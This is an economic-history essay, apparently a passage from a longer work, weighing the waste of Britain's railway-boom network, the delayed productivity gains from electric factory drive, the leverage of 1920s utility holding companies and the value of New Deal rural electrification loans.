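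A planner who thinks this way designs for short trips. Lines pass through the towns along the way and meet at junctions, and several cities share a trunk line. For example, in Casson's design one trunk line from London serves both Southampton and Bristol, whereas the actual companies built a separate line to each.

His network would have needed 7,000 fewer miles of track, or 35 percent less, but would have cost only about 25 percent less because some places would have needed more facilities. Each mile would therefore have cost about 15 percent more than a mile of the actual network.

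The 7,000 surplus miles cost about £320 million of the £1,282 million spent, and by the terms of the design they added no service. At 5 percent interest, that waste cost the country about 0.75 percent of national income a year, plus the expense of running the extra lines. Passengers alone were gaining about 6 percent of national income a year, so the network was easily worth having even though about a quarter of the money was wasted. Rival lines may also have kept fares down, a benefit that a comparison of mileage and cost leaves out.

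Casson's figure is close to what railway experts estimated much earlier. In 1853 Samuel Laing, a railway company chairman, told a parliamentary committee that about 25 percent of the system's cost had been wasted. Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer, first estimated 14 to 18 percent, then about 25 percent within a few years. These estimates were informal, but they covered a network of about 7,000 miles, which suggests that much of the waste dates from the first two booms.

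### Whether a planner could have known

Casson believes that a modest policy change in 1845 would have avoided most of the waste. He would have strengthened the Board of Trade's small railway office, a government body that reviewed proposed lines for about a year. Odlyzko doubts that this would have helped, for two reasons besides the fashion for direct lines.

Almost everyone misjudged where the traffic would come from. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average trip of 31 miles, but in 1843 it was 14. Other companies' forecasts were often out by about a factor of two. In the 1840s a Belgian engineer, Henri-Guillaume Desart, worked out a gravity model, in which traffic between two places rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. A London newspaper reported it in 1846 but concluded that the pattern was "the reverse in England."

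People also expected traffic to build up for a year or two after a line opened and then stay level. In 1849 *The Times* predicted that traffic would nearly double by 1875. A leading financial analyst dismissed the forecast as unrealistic, but revenue had doubled by 1857.

The railway office had no engineers, and the main lines to Bristol and Southampton were already open. Parliament approved 49 percent of the schemes it considered in both 1845, when the office advised it, and 1846, when it did not. John Hawkshaw told fellow engineers at a meeting in 1852 that government planners would have imposed "rigid unbending straight lines". No one there is recorded as disagreeing, but this is weak evidence because engineers had profited from private building. The forecasting errors are well documented, however, and a planner in 1845 would probably have made them too.

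Odlyzko's case is weaker for later decades, but he thinks planners in the 1860s could have designed a better expansion even without good forecasts, by weighing the demands of different towns together instead of judging each scheme separately. About two thirds of the 1914 network opened after 1851, so better planning could still have saved a lot.

### The planned networks of Europe

William Quinn, who wrote a history of bubbles with John Turner, told Harford that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally. The clearest contrast is Belgium, whose government designed a national system soon after independence and by the early 1840s had built and was running 345 miles of railway, the densest network in the world for the country's size.

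Nobody has yet measured how much waste the planned systems contained. Odlyzko suggests repeating Casson's exercise for Belgium, and for Ireland, where a royal commission designed a national network in the late 1830s. Without such studies, we can't compare Britain's 35 percent surplus with that of a planned network, which could also have surplus lines, or too few lines.

High railway use in England is evidence against Quinn's criticism. In the mid-1890s the English made 26.5 train journeys a year each and the French 9.1, and Leunig found that Denmark, Prussia, the Netherlands and several others were also well behind. Britain was richer, which explains some of the difference, so these figures don't show that the bubble produced a better service, though they make it hard to argue that it produced a worse one.

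Planning could also have taken longer, and the delay could have cancelled the savings. In 1865, passengers gained about £19 million from the railways, shippers gained at most £27 million, and the companies earned about £20 million. Each year without the network would therefore have cost the country up to £66 million, less about £17 million of interest saved by building later. If a plan had saved a quarter of the £455 million that railways had cost, or £114 million, then by a rough estimate a delay of a little over two years would have cancelled the saving at the upper figure.

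Ireland's commission took almost two years just to produce its design. But the yearly gains were much smaller in the 1840s, when the choice arose, so Britain could have waited longer without losing as much. Planners could also have started on the obvious lines while they worked out the rest.

### The surplus lines and the banks

Some British lines were built too early, while others duplicated other lines. Traffic growth eventually made many of the early lines worthwhile. Revenue per mile rose from £2,080 in 1850 to £5,900 in 1913, and earnings on capital partly recovered. But Casson found that even after sixty years of growth, a third of the mileage built was unnecessary for the traffic of 1914, although passengers did use those lines.

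No study has identified which boom produced each of the 7,000 surplus miles, so the return on the 1840s lines alone is unknown. If Laing and Stephenson were right, between a seventh and a quarter of the money had gone to waste by the early 1850s. The collapse also prevented some waste. Parliament had authorised about 11,500 miles in Britain by the end of 1852, but companies had opened only 6,805 by 1853.

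The collapse hurt many families, but it did not bring down the banking system. Quinn argues that a bust has limited effects when banks stay out of the boom, as they mostly did in the 1840s. Parliament generally limited a railway's loans to a quarter of its capital, and in 1850 bonds made up £55 million of the £240 million invested. A company that earned too little could cut its dividend without defaulting. Shareholders bore most of the losses, which were spread over more than four years because share prices fell slowly and companies collected payment for their shares in stages.

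The 1860s boom lacked these protections. Banks and finance houses had lent against the bonds of half-built lines, and when credit ran short in 1866, both they and the railways were in trouble. The two booms cost about the same and added a similar length of track, so the difference in the damage to lenders came more from how Britain paid for the lines than from how many it built.

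## What electricity added to American output

Railroads carried goods that boats and wagons had carried before, so Fogel could start from boat and wagon rates. Electricity is harder to value because it did many different things. In factories it replaced steam engines and the shafts they turned, and in lighting it replaced gas. It also made new goods possible, such as the radio, which had no earlier price for comparison. Each use needs its own counterfactual, and for some uses nobody knows what people would have done without electricity.

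There seems to be no accepted estimate of the social saving from electricity comparable to Fogel's for railroads. Leunig lists economic historians' estimates for several other inventions: 0.2 percent of national income for steam engines in Britain in 1800, 1.65 percent for England's toll roads in 1815, about 1 percent for Ford's new production methods in 1916, and 2.3 percent for cinema in the United States in 1938. He lists none for electric power or light.

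To make the cinema estimate, the economic historian Gerben Bakker had to decide what films replaced, and he chose live entertainment. The same method gives only 0.32 percent for Britain, largely because live shows were much cheaper there.

By a rough estimate, electric drive saved factories little on fuel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reports that fuel for power usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, and that electric drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving is only 0.75 percent of production costs. Manufacturers soon decided that cheaper power was a minor benefit of electric drive. Samuel Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

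### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

For most of the nineteenth century, a factory had one water wheel or steam engine. It turned *line shafts*, steel or iron rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if workers were using only a few machines. By estimates from the time, turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

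Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883, at first to replace the engine that drove a factory's machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some companies moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept working, and could put machines that did related jobs near each other. In 1893 the owners of a cotton mill in South Carolina chose a group-drive system with 17 motors, although it was the most expensive system they were offered.

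*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because every motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. But it let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. With no belts overhead, cranes could move heavy pieces, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) also lists lighter buildings and single-storey plants among the changes. Factories had stacked floors to keep machines close to the engine, but wires could carry power across one large floor just as easily.

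The table sets the spread of electric motors beside productivity in American manufacturing, using figures that Devine collected.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

In the 1920s, factories increased their output by 64 percent with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. In the previous two decades, they had needed more and more capital for each unit of output.

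Nobody collected figures on how many factories had unit drive. Devine infers from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that it became the most common kind of electric drive only after the First World War. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their models to it, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses. So although half of factory power was electric by 1919, many electrified factories probably still had shafts and belts.

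### Paul David's explanation of the delay

The economist Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that the same had been true of electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881 (History News Network, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*). But in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Electricity came to supply half of factory power around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly soon afterwards.

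David argues that most of the gain came from redesigning the factory, and few owners would tear down a working factory to get it. Suppose an electric factory costs 100 to build and saves 4 a year compared with an existing steam-powered one. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the interest on 100 is 5 a year, so the owner should keep the old factory. Once it wears out, another steam factory would cost perhaps 90, so the electric one costs only 10 more and is worth building. Even if everyone understood the new technology perfectly, it would spread only about as fast as old factories wore out or growing industries needed new ones.

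Engineers also had to learn how to lay out the new plants. Most factories that used motors in 1909 made their own electricity, but by 1919 power companies supplied the power for 57 percent of motor capacity, which made electric drive practical for small firms. According to History News Network, the end of cheap immigrant labour in the 1920s gave owners a stronger reason to reorganise their factories.

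David compared industries and attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. This is the weakest part of his argument, because industries that bought many motors may have been improving for other reasons, such as mass production. The First World War also disrupted production in the 1910s, which makes that decade a poor baseline. Bakker and colleagues looked at six sectors whose productivity growth fell by at least 2 percentage points in the 1910s and found that it rose by an average of 4.8 points in the 1920s, so some of the 1920s boom was probably a recovery.

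Some economists also doubted that computers would follow the same path as electricity, and David later published further evidence against their view. But even if the parallel holds, electricity is one case of a long delay, so it can't be used to predict how long the next one will be.

### Growth accounting

Most estimates of what electricity contributed come from *growth accounting*, which divides an economy's growth among its sources:

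growth in output = capital's share of income × growth in capital + labour's share of income × growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity

If capital earns 30 percent of income and grows by 4 percent, it contributes 1.2 percentage points to output growth. If labour earns the other 70 percent and grows by 1 percent, it contributes 0.7 points. If output grows by 4 percent, the remaining 2.1 points are growth in total factor productivity.

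Researchers calculate the part due to electricity as the sum of up to three things. The first is the growth in electrical equipment, multiplied by the equipment's share of income. The second is the rise in productivity in the industries that make electricity and electrical machinery, multiplied by their share of the economy. Researchers may also add spillovers, which are productivity gains in industries that use electricity, beyond what the equipment itself earns.

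Growth accounting gives a larger figure than the social saving. As Crafts explains, the social saving measures how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Growth accounting measures, after the fact, how much the technology contributed, and ignores what the same capital and labour would otherwise have done. Suppose a company spends 100 on motors and generators that earn 12 a year, when steam engines for the same money would have earned 10. A growth accountant credits electricity with all 12, counting 10 as the ordinary return on capital and 2 as higher productivity, while the social saving is only 2.

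If a company builds a power station that nobody uses, capital grows but output doesn't. Growth accounting records a contribution from capital and an equal fall in productivity, which cancel out. Someone who reports only the contribution from capital will therefore count the unused power station as a benefit.

### Estimates for the 1920s

In a 2002 growth-accounting study, Crafts found that electricity made a sizeable contribution to American productivity only from 1920 onwards. Bakker and colleagues later rebuilt the accounts for 1899 to 1941, industry by industry. They estimate that total factor productivity in the economy outside government grew by 1.63 percent a year in the 1920s. The electrical industries contributed 0.07 percentage points of this directly, and spillovers to the rest of manufacturing contributed 0.16, for a total of 0.23 points, or about 14 percent of the growth.

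The spillovers account for most of that figure and are its least certain part. Bakker and colleagues used a method similar to David's to test whether productivity growth sped up more in the manufacturing industries where motors per hour of work grew fastest. They found that it did in the 1920s, but saw no clear effect in the 1930s. They warn that there is no agreed way to measure spillovers and that readers should treat the results with caution.

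Estimates of electricity's share vary widely. The 0.16 points of spillovers are about an eighth of manufacturing's own contribution to productivity growth in the 1920s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, cites David's work and a 2019 version of Bakker and colleagues' accounts for estimates that electricity accounted for a quarter to a half of manufacturing growth. Electricity was probably a substantial cause of the boom but not the main one.

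Other changes mattered as well. Between 1899 and 1941, wholesale and retail trade, railroads and farming added most to productivity growth. Workers also spent more years in school. After allowing for this, Bakker and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year over the whole period, compared with the older estimate of 1.7 percent. Since this measure is the output growth that remains after counting growth in inputs, any input that researchers measure badly can look like a gain from technology.

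Over ten years, 0.23 points a year adds up to about 2.3 percent of output. That is half of Fogel's figure for all rail freight in 1890, but the two are not really comparable. The electrical figure covers only one decade's gains and leaves out electricity's effects on productivity outside manufacturing and the comfort of electric light at home. It also excludes the ordinary return on electrical equipment, which is appropriate here because the money could have earned a return elsewhere.

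### Places with cheap power

National figures can't show whether the delay came from the technology itself or from the slow spread of cheap electricity. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Powering Up Productivity* (2020) by comparing places and industries. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap power long before others. Industries that needed a lot of power had the most to gain.

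The data come from the manufacturing censuses of 1890 to 1940 and cover 142 industries in 134 urban areas, which made up between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most years. Fiszbein and colleagues measured how much horsepower each industry used per unit of output in 1890, before factories had much electricity. They then used a 1912 map to check whether each county had a large hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres.

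Suppose, for example, that productivity near hydropower rose by 40 percent in flour mills, which used a lot of power, and by 25 percent in clothing workshops, which used little. Elsewhere, it rose by 30 percent in flour mills and 25 percent in clothing workshops. The gap between the industries is 15 points near hydropower and 5 points elsewhere, so the comparison attributes the extra 10 points to cheap electricity. This removes the effect of any advantage that all industries in a county shared, such as a good river port, and of any improvement that an industry made everywhere.

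Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity's effects were slow to arrive nationally but fast wherever power was cheap. Energy-intensive industries near hydropower were already pulling ahead in 1900. By 1920, access to hydropower had raised labour productivity by about 10 percent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than in one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these factories were also using more capital and employing workers in a wider variety of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay as earlier researchers.

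This is good evidence against the idea that every factory needed decades to learn how to use electricity. It fits David's account better than it first appears, since he also thought factories needed cheap power from outside. But it suggests that much of the delay blamed on factory owners was due to the electricity supply.

The method can't give a national total. If electricity helped flour mills and clothing workshops equally, the comparison would show none of the gain. Like the county comparisons for railroads, it would also count some relocation as growth. Part of the higher output per worker came from extra machinery, which cost money.

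*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2021) compared places with better and worse access to electricity and found that electrification also moved workers out of farming. This was a large social change, but how much it added to output depends on how much more those workers produced in their new jobs.

### Inside individual factories

Damron used state reports on the output, workers, machinery and power source of individual cotton mills in North Carolina. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Mills that electrified might have had better managers to begin with, so he compared each mill with itself before and after the change. Electrification raised output per worker by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent, relative to mills that had not switched.

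These gains are well below what electrical engineers had promised. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a Columbia professor who co-founded a company that made motors, said that factories often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same space, machines and workers. He was summarising reports from satisfied manufacturers, which probably explains much of the difference.

Reorganising the factory seems to have mattered most. The mills added machinery and horsepower per worker, but this explains little of the rise in output. Damron found no sign that they ran more night shifts or made better cloth. Mills that relied entirely on electricity were much more productive than those that combined it with steam or water power, which fits David's argument. But this comparison doesn't account for the possibility that better mills were more likely to electrify fully.

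Many factories were slow to switch to electricity. Mills with steam engines switched sooner than mills with water wheels, which Damron attributes to the money already sunk in waterpower. In other industries, corporations were much more likely to use electricity than individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those slightly farther away were no more likely to use it than the most distant ones.

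The mill results allow a rough check on the national estimates. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, and electricity supplied nearly 80 percent of factory power by 1929. If electrification raised total factor productivity by 9 percent in every factory that used it, the total gain would be 0.25 × 0.8 × 9 percent, or about 1.8 percent of output, close to the 2.3 percent from Bakker and colleagues' figures for the 1920s. The agreement is partly luck, because cotton mills in one state may not resemble Detroit car plants and the two figures cover different periods. Still, two different methods give a gain from factory electrification of around 2 percent of output, and neither includes the gains to households.

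Workers shared unevenly in these gains. Pay in the mills rose by about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and 3.5 percent for the best-paid women, but did not change for the lowest-paid men or women.

### Whether a delayed payoff justifies building early

Electricity disappointed people in 1900 and brought gains in the 1920s, but this history is only limited evidence that early overinvestment in a technology is necessary for later gains. As with railroads built ahead of demand, early capacity is worth less when the gains are delayed, especially if the equipment wears out in the meantime.

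Suppose a power station costs 100 and lasts 25 years. Factories can make little use of it at first, so it yields society 2 a year for twenty years and 20 a year after that. At a 5 percent discount rate, building it now loses society 42, even though the technology proves valuable, because the station is nearly worn out when its benefits rise. Building the same station in twenty years gains society 69 in today's terms.

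Early electrical equipment also became obsolete. Until after 1900, nearly all industrial motors ran on direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances. The factories of the 1920s relied increasingly on alternating current, which power companies generated with steam turbines that were cheaper than the old engines. Extra power stations built in 1895 would therefore mostly have been the wrong kind. Railways were better to build early in this respect, because cuttings and tunnels are still useful after the rails wear out.

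The best argument for building early comes from Fiszbein and colleagues. If factories gained quickly wherever power was cheap, supplying more power sooner would have brought some of those gains forward. Earlier power lines would have helped where factories lacked affordable power, as in much of North Carolina, but extra capacity would have sat idle where owners first had to rebuild old factories full of shafts. Both obstacles were common, so the evidence supports extending lines to places with industries that needed a lot of power, but not building surplus power stations everywhere. Many of those lines might have paid for themselves, in which case they would not have been overbuilding.

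Early investment can also teach people how to use a technology, a spillover that benefits later users without their paying for it, but a few working examples may be enough to produce it. General Electric could show customers its own plant. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, which probably sped up the switch to electric motors more than another generator would have.

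In 1900 nobody could tell whether electricity's payoff was delayed or would never come, because productivity figures would probably have been weak in either case. Historians study electricity because it turned out well, but even a successful technology doesn't guarantee gains to those who have the equipment. Bakker and colleagues note that by the 1930s many German and American manufacturers were using similar techniques. Yet German factories produced 45 percent as much per hour as American ones in 1936, down from 60 percent in 1909, and more than half of the gap came from using their equipment and workers less efficiently.

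## Power companies in the 1920s and rural lines in the 1930s

Factories gained from electricity soon after cheap power reached them, so the companies that built power stations and lines had a large influence on when those gains came. Investors put large sums into these companies in the 1920s, and many lost their money after 1929. In the 1930s the federal government lent money to build lines to farms that the same companies had mostly declined to serve.

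Samuel Insull, the best-known of the private builders, had been Thomas Edison's secretary before he took over the small Chicago Edison company. Brewminate's *Powering a Generation* describes the idea that made his name. A power company needs enough equipment for its busiest hour, which in the early years came in the evening, when customers turned on their lights. The equipment sat idle for most of the day, so Insull looked for customers who would use power at other times and bring in revenue without requiring another generator. Other companies also looked for such customers. The *load factor*, which is average use divided by peak use, measures how fully a company uses its equipment. Lighting fell from 85 percent of the industry's revenue in 1902 to 61 percent in 1917, according to Gould (1946), in *Electric Light and Power*, because sales to factories and street railways grew faster.

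### Debt on top of debt

Insull and his rivals expanded through *holding companies*, which mainly own shares in other companies. According to a Jotwell review of their work, the law professors Steven Bank and Brian Cheffins suggest that local utilities attracted holding companies because they were small, isolated and short of capital. A large group could also supply engineers. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) gives a less flattering reason too. A group could charge its own subsidiaries for services, and state regulators, who set electricity prices to cover costs, could not easily see what those services had really cost.

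The number of generating companies fell from about 4,300 to 1,600 in the 1920s. By 1931 the 40 largest holding companies controlled 89 percent of the country's power output. One of them, Electric Bond and Share, had more than 150 subsidiaries in 16 states, with at least seven layers of companies between the top and the bottom.

Each layer could borrow. Suppose a local utility's plant cost 100, and the utility borrowed half of that at 5 percent. A holding company bought all the utility's shares for 50, borrowing 30 of that at 6 percent. A second holding company bought all the first one's shares for the remaining 20, borrowing 12 of that at 7 percent, so its own shareholders put in only 8. The table shows what is left for shareholders at each layer after interest.

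| Plant's yearly earnings | Utility | First holding company | Top holding company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

In a good year the plant returns 8 percent and shareholders in the top company earn 36 percent. If the plant's earnings fall by a quarter, those shareholders' profit falls by 70 percent. If earnings fall by 40 percent, the top company can't pay its interest, but the utility at the bottom can still pay its own lenders twice over and its customers notice no change.

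Holding companies could also borrow without building anything. If the first holding company had paid 70 for the utility's shares instead of 50, the extra 20 would have gone to the previous owners. When share prices fell, later investors would have lost money that earlier ones had already taken out. Neither the higher price nor the later fall would have changed the power station itself.

Insull's group collapsed in 1932. Several other heavily indebted companies also defaulted when the Depression cut demand, and Pérez-González reports substantial losses for bondholders and minority shareholders. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) quotes a historian who traces the New Deal's laws to the collapse of Insull's empire. These laws included the first federal securities laws and the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935.

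The Act made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and get its approval before issuing securities. Its most controversial clause, which the industry called the "death sentence", allowed each group to keep only one geographically connected system. The industry fought the Act in court until 1946, when the Supreme Court upheld the clause. By the early 1950s nearly every group had complied. Holding companies controlled 86 percent of the utilities in Pérez-González's sample in 1935 and 41 percent of those he could trace in 1955. Congress's repeal of the Act took effect in February 2006, more than 25 years after the SEC first recommended it, according to *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006).

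### Power stations after 1929

Heavy losses on securities don't show that the companies built too many power stations. Gould's figures for capacity and output are a better guide. The last column of the table shows the electricity generated as a share of what the equipment would have produced running at full power all year.

| Year | Capacity (million horsepower) | Electricity generated (billion kilowatt-hours) | Share of maximum output |
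|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 20.3 | 40.3 | 30% |
| 1927 | 35.7 | 74.7 | 32% |
| 1932 | 48.0 | 79.7 | 25% |
| 1937 | 50.2 | 121.1 | 37% |

During the boom of the mid-1920s, power companies' output grew slightly faster than their capacity. Between 1927 and 1932, they increased capacity by a third, while output rose by only 7 percent. Sales fell by 14 percent between 1929 and 1932. If companies had used their equipment as heavily in 1932 as in 1927, they would have needed about a fifth less of it.

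The surplus didn't last, because over the next five years output rose by 52 percent and capacity by only 5 percent. Judging by Gould's yearly sales index, by about 1935 or 1936 companies were again using their equipment as heavily as in 1927. In 1935, according to *Present Central Station Capacity in the Electric Power Industry* (1935), the government's first national power survey forecast critical shortages in almost every part of the country. The industry's trade association replied that its members could carry 20 percent more load, but even that would not have been a large surplus.

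The stations of the late 1920s were therefore not useless, but they were built before they were needed, and the cost of building early was the interest on idle equipment. If the idle share rose steadily from zero in 1929 to a fifth in 1932 and fell back to zero by early 1936, interest at 5 percent would have come to about 3 percent of the cost of all the equipment. This estimate is rough, and national totals could hide a lasting surplus in some regions. The interest is still tiny compared with the losses that a fall in earnings could cause at the top of a holding company.

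The new equipment was useful even during the slump. Power stations burned 1.84 pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour in 1927 and 1.47 pounds in 1932. The difference saved about 8.5 million tons of coal on the electricity that fuel-burning stations generated in 1932. Gould attributes such gains mainly to better equipment. When demand fell, companies could also idle their oldest and least efficient machines first.

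The companies were also lucky that demand recovered so quickly. If sales had stayed at their 1932 level for a decade, the stations would look like a serious mistake. The power companies' timing was much better than that of the railway companies whose building ended in the Panic of 1873, but neither group had foreseen the slump it faced.

### What holding companies did to costs and prices

Holding companies appeared to run utilities better, which might have justified their financial risks. Pérez-González found that in 1937 and 1939, before the SEC began breaking up groups, utilities in groups produced about 25 percent more from the same inputs than independent ones, lost 16 percent less power in delivery and charged 23 percent less. Utilities beneath four or more layers of companies had no such productivity advantage.

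These comparisons can't show whether the groups improved utilities or bought better ones. Pérez-González separated the two using the death sentence clause, which made groups with utilities scattered across the country give up most of them but let compact groups keep theirs. Utilities in the most scattered third of cases were 2.9 times as likely to be independent by 1955 as those in the least scattered third, for reasons unrelated to how well each was run.

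Utilities that became independent because of the Act did better than those that stayed in groups. Their operating profits, which averaged about 9 percent of assets, rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, and they produced perhaps 25 to 35 percent more. They also lost about a fifth less power. Prices didn't change on average, but they fell at utilities whose former owners had challenged the Act in court, which suggests that those owners had been overcharging customers.

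The estimates are imprecise because they rest on 179 utilities, and Pérez-González can't rule out efficiency gains below 10 percent. Utilities far from head office may also have gained from growing cities as well as from independence, since many groups had their offices in the North, and the South and West grew quickly after the war. When he adjusted for the characteristics of each utility, the gain in output shrank, but the gain in efficiency remained.

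Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, used share prices to reach a more favourable view of the groups. If holding companies had been draining money from their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when Congress seemed likely to pass the Act. Instead, the shares of both subsidiaries and holding companies fell, and both rose when the Act seemed less likely to pass. Mahoney concludes that the subsidiaries' outside shareholders benefited from having a controlling owner.

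Both results could be right, because shareholders and customers have different interests. A subsidiary might be worth more inside a group partly because the group was good at getting high prices past regulators. Pérez-González also found that groups were better at arranging their debts to reduce taxes, which helps shareholders at the expense of taxpayers. Investors in 1935 may have expected a chaotic breakup, but the SEC took more than fifteen years to carry it out. The evidence on efficiency is mostly unfavorable to the groups by the 1940s, but it is less informative about the 1920s, when small utilities still needed the groups' capital and engineers.

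### Farms without power

By 1930 about 85 percent of non-farm homes had electricity, but only about 10 percent of farms did. Power companies cited cost as the reason, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but about three in the country. In the 1920s the industry's trade association supervised an experiment that ran lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

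Capital was plentiful in the 1920s, when investors financed companies stacked seven layers deep, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why companies built so few rural lines. Holding companies could borrow against utilities that already had customers, and buying one was quicker than signing up farmers at three per mile of line. They had little reason to build rural lines, because the builder could collect only the electricity bills, while much of the benefit went to farmers through easier housework and higher land values.

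In 1935 President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money for 25 years at about 3 percent, when similar loans cost about 6 percent. Most private utilities didn't apply, because they thought the electricity rates it required would be unprofitable. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that about 90 percent of the REA's money went to cooperatives formed by farmers. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers. By 1940 the REA had financed more than 250,000 miles of line and connected 956,000 farms, which more than doubled the number of farms with electricity.

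Private companies sent people to the farmers' meetings to raise doubts about the risk, although a member could lose only a $5 fee. The REA trained managers and accountants for the cooperatives, and its engineers doubled the distance between poles. The cost of a line fell from $2,000 to $850 a mile.

This last change probably mattered more than the cheap loans. With three farms to the mile, 6 percent interest on a line costing $2,000 a mile comes to $40 a year for each farm. At $850 a mile it comes to $17, and cutting the rate to 3 percent lowers it to $8.50. So private companies had some reason to think that rural lines wouldn't pay, but they hadn't looked hard enough for a cheaper way to build them.

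The cooperatives mostly bought their power wholesale, and less than 4 percent of the REA's lending went to generating stations. Rural lines therefore used stations that others had built, but they used little of the idle capacity. Farms took only 2.6 percent of the electricity sold in 1937.

### What the rural lines were worth

Kitchens and Fishback measured the effects of the REA's first loans in 1,377 mostly rural counties. They compared changes between about 1930 and 1940 in counties that received more or less money per farm, controlling for other New Deal programmes, conditions in 1930, and the distance to existing power stations and lines. They also checked whether the REA had picked counties that were already doing better, by testing whether the later loans were correlated with changes in the 1920s. They found no correlation once they included the controls.

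The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, raised the value of output per farm by about 5 percent. Output per farm fell by 5 percent over the decade in counties with loans, and would have fallen by about 10 percent without the loans. The loans also raised farm property values by 4 to 5 percent per acre and lowered infant mortality by about 4 percent. Factories, shops and population changed little.

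The selection of counties remains a concern because distance to the grid explains only about 3 percent of the variation in loans. Farmers who could organise a cooperative in 1937 may also have been recovering faster from the Depression, and a test on the 1920s would not detect this.

The cost to taxpayers was small. Kitchens and Fishback calculated that lending at 3 percent instead of 5 gave borrowers a subsidy worth 19 percent of the loan. By the end of 1942 only 0.7 percent of borrowers were behind on principal payments, and most were ahead. But farmers repaid the loans through their bills, so the cost to society was the full cost of the lines, which Kitchens and Fishback don't compare with the benefits.

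Lewis and Severnini studied 2,162 rural counties from 1930 to 1960, when more than 600 large power stations opened. Companies placed the stations mainly to supply cities, and rural customers used less than 10 percent of the output. So counties closer to a station got electricity sooner for reasons that had little to do with the counties themselves. Land in those counties became more valuable, while local wages hardly changed.

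Lewis and Severnini estimate from the rise in land values that electricity was worth $2,400 a year to the average farm in 1990 dollars, or 24 percent of its income. About 60 percent of this came from better living conditions in the home and the rest from better farming. They put the cost of a mile of line at $13,500 to $16,000 in the early 1930s and below $7,200 under the REA. With three farms to the mile, the benefits would cover the cost of the cheaper line in a year.

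That seems too good to be true, and the calculation could magnify a small error. Moving a large power station 10 miles closer raised farmland values by 0.45 percent and the share of farms with electricity by only 0.34 percentage points. To get the value of connecting a farm, Lewis and Severnini in effect multiplied the first number by about 300. If a station also raised land values slightly in another way, such as through new roads, they multiplied that effect by about 300 too.

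Farmers' behaviour also suggests a lower figure. A small diesel generator cost $2,300 to $5,200 to buy and at least $500 a year to run. If electricity was worth $2,400 a year, a generator would have paid for itself in less than three years, yet fewer than 4 percent of farms had one. Farmers may have lacked credit, and a small generator couldn't do everything a power line could. Even if the true benefit were a quarter of the estimate, a mile of line would still return 25 percent a year.

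### Whether the lines only came sooner

Private companies were already slowly extending lines, and the share of farms with electricity rose from 3 percent in 1925 to 10 percent in 1930. At that pace, it would have reached 90 percent in the late 1980s, but it actually did so by 1950. The pace would surely have picked up as farm incomes recovered and lines became cheaper. So the REA, like the railroad land grants, brought many lines forward by some years, perhaps a decade or more, and only the gains in those years count as its benefits.

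Those gains were probably enough to justify the lines. Interest at 5 percent on a mile of line costing $7,200 is $360 a year, and three farms would gain $720 even if Lewis and Severnini overstated the benefit tenfold. Unlike the owners of old factories, farmers could use the power without rebuilding anything first. Federal loan programmes helped households buy appliances, and the REA estimated that running water alone could save a family of five 300 hours a year of carrying water.

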